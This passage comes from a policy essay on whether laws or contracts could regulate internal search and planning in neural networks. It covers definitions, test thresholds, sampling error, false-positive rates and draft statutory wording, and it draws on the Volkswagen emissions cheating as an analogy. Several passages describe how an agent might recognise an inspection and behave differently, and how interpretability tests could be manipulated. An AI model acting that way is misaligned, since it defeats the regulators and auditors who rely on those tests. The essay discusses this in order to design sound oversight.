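| Leela's policy network | Undetermined: no known objective function | Undetermined: depends on the opponent | Undetermined: no goal input or known internal goal | Covered: on hard puzzles | Undetermined: may not compare lines |
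| Sokoban network | Undetermined: objective is implicit | Undetermined: no agreed baseline | Undetermined: edits change routes, not the goal | Covered: future pushes affect its moves | Covered: evaluation is the weakest part |
| Language models | Undetermined: best evidence is from toy regression | Undetermined: nobody can list the outcomes | Covered: for everyday requests | Covered: some models, for some words | Undetermined: no clear evidence that they evaluate plans |

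Sixteen of the 30 entries are undetermined. More research could settle some of them, such as whether Leela compares lines of play, but not the ones for optimization power, because an inspector can't calculate a score until someone chooses a baseline.

Lookahead is the only definition that classifies every system, but some of those classifications apply only to certain inputs, and a law has to classify the whole network. The classifications also depend on requiring a causal intervention rather than just a probe. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that always writes the same word, or of one that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though neither task requires planning.

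### Five choices behind a number

A definition can give clear answers without containing a number. Du and Chung turned the Sokoban findings into a checklist for scoring what their AI agents discovered, and one item requires probes to perform "substantially" better than an appropriate baseline. Ma and Rui use the same word in both of their definitions, once for how well a probe predicts the coming rhyme and once for how far a swap redirects it. Researchers can leave the word undefined because readers can examine the data and judge, but an inspector has to replace it with a figure.

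Suppose a regulator wants to limit lookahead in chess networks, the best-studied case. It first needs a measure, such as the share of positions where replacing the activations for a future move changes the move the network plays. It then needs a test distribution, such as positions drawn at random from last year's online games, and a cut-off, say 10% of positions. It also has to decide how often the test may wrongly fail a network whose true rate is below 10%, or wrongly pass one whose true rate is above it.

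The last choice is who runs the test and with what access. An outside laboratory would need the weights, or at least a connection that lets it read and replace activations. It would also need evidence that the network it tests is the one the developer releases. The developer could run the test more cheaply on its own computers, but it has an interest in the result.

Changing any of these five choices can change whether the same network meets the threshold. The 10% figure would be the hardest to defend, because no published study appears to link a given frequency of lookahead to a given amount of harm. Compute thresholds are somewhat arbitrary too, but models trained with more compute are generally more capable.

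### How much a sample can show

Networks may plan on some inputs and not on others, so a test for planning gives a rate. Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 of 60 programming tasks, or 22%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 34%.

The 36 tasks that received neither label create more uncertainty than the sample size does. If all of them involved planning that the test missed, the rate would be 49 out of 60, or 82%. If none did, it would be 13 out of 60, or 22%. If an inspector left them out, it would be 13 out of 24, or 54%. The rate could therefore fall above or below a 50% cut-off, depending on how unclassified tasks are treated. The researchers used only tasks that the model solved, so the result doesn't cover tasks where it failed.

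Finding no planning at all is weaker evidence than it sounds. As an illustration, suppose an inspector tries 300 independent inputs and the test detects nothing. If the test would detect planning on 1% of all inputs, the chance of this result is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. For a product that handles a million requests a day, that is 10,000 requests a day. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 inputs without a detection.

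This calculation puts an upper bound on how often the test would detect planning, which may be less often than planning occurs. If the test catches half of all cases, a detection rate of 1% means that the network plans on 2% of inputs. If the network plans in a form that the test can't read, the detection rate is zero however much it plans, and testing more inputs won't change that. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that credibly showing a dangerous mechanism is absent is a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

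The inputs also have to be independent. Ma and Rui tested Gemma-3-27B on five pairs of prompts, with 20 random samples for each pair. At the most responsive layer, the swap redirected the rhyme in 63% of the 100 samples. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 54% to 72%. But the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so Ma and Rui treated each pair, not each sample, as independent and got an interval of 48% to 78%. About 40 independent samples would give the same precision. A developer could therefore report a sample of 300 but learn very little from it if the prompts were nearly identical.

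### Why most flags could be wrong

A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the networks it flags. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 models, of which 1% are planners, and the test catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 planners and 495 models that are not planners.

| | Truly qualify | Don't qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
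| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, the test could flag at most about 0.9% of the models that don't qualify.

The regulator could run a second test on the flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would leave 81 correct flags and about 25 wrong ones. The two tests together would miss 19 qualifying models, compared with 10 for the first test alone. In practice, two tests that use similar probes would probably make many of the same errors.

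Trying many versions of a test makes a false alarm more likely. If an inspector runs 20 independent checks on a network, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Searching for a plan across many layers and features therefore requires a stricter cut-off for each check.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common qualifying models are. If half of the 10,000 models qualified, about 95% of the flags would be correct. The regulator therefore needs a rough estimate of how many models qualify before it can interpret the results. It also needs to know the test's error rates, which it can measure only on networks whose status is already known. Researchers could build small networks of this kind by hand, but the error rates might differ greatly from those on a large trained model.

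The consequences of a flag matter as much as its accuracy, because a regulator could perhaps justify 495 unnecessary follow-up examinations but could hardly justify as many unnecessary bans.

### What happened with vehicle emissions

Once a legal limit depends on a test, developers have a reason to improve the test result without improving what the test is meant to measure. Carmakers have done this with emissions tests, legally and illegally.

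Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software fully turned on the emission controls only during the test. On the road, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

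EU law prohibits most such "defeat devices". Its definition covers any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to adjust the emission controls and makes them less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. This is much more concrete than any definition of internal search, yet courts have interpreted it very differently. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022), software that weakens emission controls at normal temperatures for most of the year is a prohibited device.

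England's High Court took a narrower view in July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million car owners. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the judge, Cockerill (2026), remarked that the regulations define the term "less than helpfully". She found that the claimants' reading would cover all or nearly all diesel cars of the period. Some manufacturers' readings would have left them almost free to do as they liked, provided the car passed the test. According to the High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a device counts only if its purpose is to make the controls work better when it senses the test.

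The court used this reading to reject most of the main allegations. Under a broader reading, it would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* notes that the judge declined to follow several important EU rulings. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers called the interpretation significantly narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe and said they were considering an appeal.

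Measurement was difficult too. The experts' reports came to more than 10,000 pages, and the court found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of one engine setting on emissions. Engineers understand diesel engines far better than anyone understands large neural networks, so a dispute about internal search could be even harder to resolve.

Carmakers also fitted their products to the test without breaking the rules. Under the EU's old laboratory test, cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more carbon dioxide on the road than their official figures, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*). *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) attributes lower official figures to leeway the test allowed, which manufacturers appeared to be using.

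A more realistic test replaced the old one from 2017 onwards. The gap shrank to about 8% in 2018, according to drivers' reports, and then began to grow again. Readings from on-board fuel meters, which give higher figures, put it at 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids did much worse, emitting about five times their official figure in 2023, mainly because the test overestimates how often owners drive on electricity. The test distribution is at fault here, since its assumed mix of driving doesn't match what people do.

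Neural networks could fit a planning test in similar ways. An agent might recognise the test and behave differently, which is why Cohen and colleagues distrust behavioural tests. Examining activations partly avoids this problem, but developers can also train networks in ways that change the results of an internal test. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) warns that interpretability methods applied after training can be unstable or open to manipulation.

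The High Court's solution would be hard to apply to a neural network. The purpose of an engine setting may be clear from its design, but training can produce a response to the test that nobody intended. Regulators can also check a laboratory result by measuring the same gases on the road, but there is no more trustworthy measurement of planning to check a probe's result against.

### A statute with the mesa-optimizer wording

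The simplest way to turn the mesa-optimizer definition into a law would be to restate it as a prohibition:

> No developer may release a trained neural network that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the network.

A developer could know very little before training. It could pay for an examination afterward, but the clause doesn't state what result would clear the network. This wording doesn't settle the status of any of the three kinds of trained network in the comparison table.

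Read literally, the clause covers the photograph classifier with 1,000 labels, the spam filter that scores both its labels, and perhaps an attention layer that fits a straight line. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, based on the harm the legislature had in mind, but developers could wait a long time for that ruling. US regulators accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the High Court was still settling the meaning of "defeat device" in July 2026.

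The clause contains no figure that could go out of date, but better research tools could make a network illegal long after its release. The legislature could require inspectors to judge a network by the tools available when it was released. That would be fairer to developers, but it would permanently exempt networks whose search nobody could detect at the time.

### A statute that delegates the test

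A legislature could instead state the aim and leave the measurement to a technical body:

> No developer may release a model above the compute threshold if the model exceeds the internal-planning limit published by the Standards Institute. The Institute shall publish its method, the limit and the permitted error, and review them every year. It shall exempt models that pose little risk to public safety.

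Under this clause, a developer could run the published test before release, but it would not know before training whether the finished model would pass. An annual review could also change the limit during training. The Institute could reduce this problem by giving a year's notice of any change.

The Institute would also have to decide how much of the test to reveal. If it published all the test inputs, developers could train their models on them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and describe the population of inputs, but keep the sample secret.

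The clause leaves open which heuristics it would cover. If the Institute chose a lookahead test, the compute threshold would exclude heating controls and mail-merge programs, and the main risk would be including large language models that plan ahead only to make a rhyme. The exemption for low-risk models could exclude these, but the Institute would then need to assess risk separately, and that assessment, more than the lookahead test, might determine which models are covered.

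Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommend regular reviews of any definition that decides which AI models a law covers. They name three obstacles to updating: sudden changes that disrupt companies' plans, agencies that extend their own powers, and agencies without enough expertise. Predictable review dates help limit the disruption, and a purpose clause, such as an exemption for low-risk models, limits how far agencies can extend their powers. California has a milder version of this arrangement. Its Department of Technology must assess the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*).

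Lack of expertise is the most serious obstacle here because the Institute can't adopt a reliable test until someone develops one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes checking whether companies comply with regulation as one of the field's more speculative uses. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on researchers to develop shared guidelines and notes that current rules require transparency without specifying a method.

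The draft should therefore state what happens if the Institute finds no adequate test. Otherwise, the Institute might feel obliged to publish a poor test, or might publish none and leave the ban without effect. The legislature would also need to check how far it can constitutionally delegate the decision, especially to a private standards body.

### A contract with a named expert

A contract can be much more specific. Suppose a delivery company buys a routing network, and its insurer charges more for networks that look ahead. The agreement might include this term:

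> The Supplier warrants that version 4.1 of the Network, with the settings in Schedule 1, shows lookahead on no more than 5% of 1,000 inputs that the Laboratory draws at random from the pool in Schedule 2, using the procedure in Schedule 3. If the parties dispute the result, the Expert named in Schedule 4 decides, and both parties accept that decision as final.

The supplier can run the procedure before signing, so it gets far better notice than under either statute. The result still depends partly on which inputs are drawn. A network with a true rate of 4% will show lookahead on more than 50 of the 1,000 inputs, and so fail, about one time in 20, while a network with a true rate of 6% will pass about one time in ten. The parties could make such mistakes rarer by using more inputs, or agree to repeat the test when the result is close to the cut-off.

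The last sentence of the term provides for expert determination, in which the parties let a specialist settle a narrow technical question instead of going to court. Courts generally respect such decisions unless the expert acted dishonestly or answered a question other than the one the parties set, though the rules vary by country. The expert could decide whether the laboratory followed the procedure, or whether an intervention damaged the network so badly that its result shouldn't count, but not whether 5% is a safe limit, because the parties have already fixed that figure. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for AI developers, so the contract should also name a substitute in case the expert has a conflict of interest.

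If the procedure works, a stored table of directions and the straight-line rule would both pass. A network that predicts when a bridge will close and avoids the bridge would count as looking ahead, even if that is harmless. The parties could exclude such predictions in Schedule 3 if the insurer agreed.

The term covers only version 4.1, so it would go out of date with the next software update. A contract could require the supplier to pay for a new test of each version. *Interpretability as Alignment* similarly suggests that buyers could write auditable transparency requirements into their purchasing rules. But a contract protects only its parties, and other road users whom the network might endanger have had no say in the 5% limit or the choice of expert.

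### Internal search as one factor among several

Weil and colleagues suggest judging the trigger for a rule by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly developers can predict its effect, and how well it adapts over time. They favour using compute as a first filter, then testing capabilities. Capability tests track risk more closely and adapt better to new technology, but they are harder to define and measure.

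Internal search does poorly on most of these standards. Its link to risk is plausible but unmeasured, developers can move the search into outside code, and they can't easily predict whether a model will meet the definition. However, it could reveal differences that the other triggers miss. Two models might use the same amount of compute and score the same on every capability test, while only one of them plans towards a goal that never appears in its output. If researchers could detect that difference reliably, they would have good reason to examine the planning model more closely.

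Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute thresholds might also lead developers to stop training just below the limit, which could leave a model more prone to errors. But they warn that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty. A law that required regulators to "consider" internal search along with other factors would face this objection.

A more predictable option is to give the extra factor a fixed effect. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies does this with training data. It prohibits certain investments in systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but lowers the limit to 10²⁴ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A safety law could similarly require an extra capability test, at a lower compute threshold, for any model with confirmed long-range planning. Developers would then know exactly which requirements a positive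 result would trigger.

A compute filter would also make the flags more reliable. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 models exceed the filter and that 20 of them qualify. With the same error rates as before, the test would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag one or two, so more than 90% of flags would be correct. However, the regulator would never test the other 80 qualifying models. That may be acceptable if they are mostly small networks that play games, but not if some are efficient models with dangerous abilities.

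A positive test result should be able to add a duty, but a negative one shouldn't remove a duty that compute or capability has already triggered. The sampling figures support treating the results differently, since a test that finds nothing may have used too few inputs or looked for the wrong kind of plan. But developers who give inspectors more access would run a greater risk of extra duties, so the law would need to require the same access from every developer above the filter.

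If nearly every model above the compute filter uses internal search, adding internal search to the law would change few decisions. The regulator could check this by having several laboratories test the same models for a year, without legal consequences. If the laboratories disagreed, or if every model met the definition, the regulator would have good reason to leave internal search out of the law.
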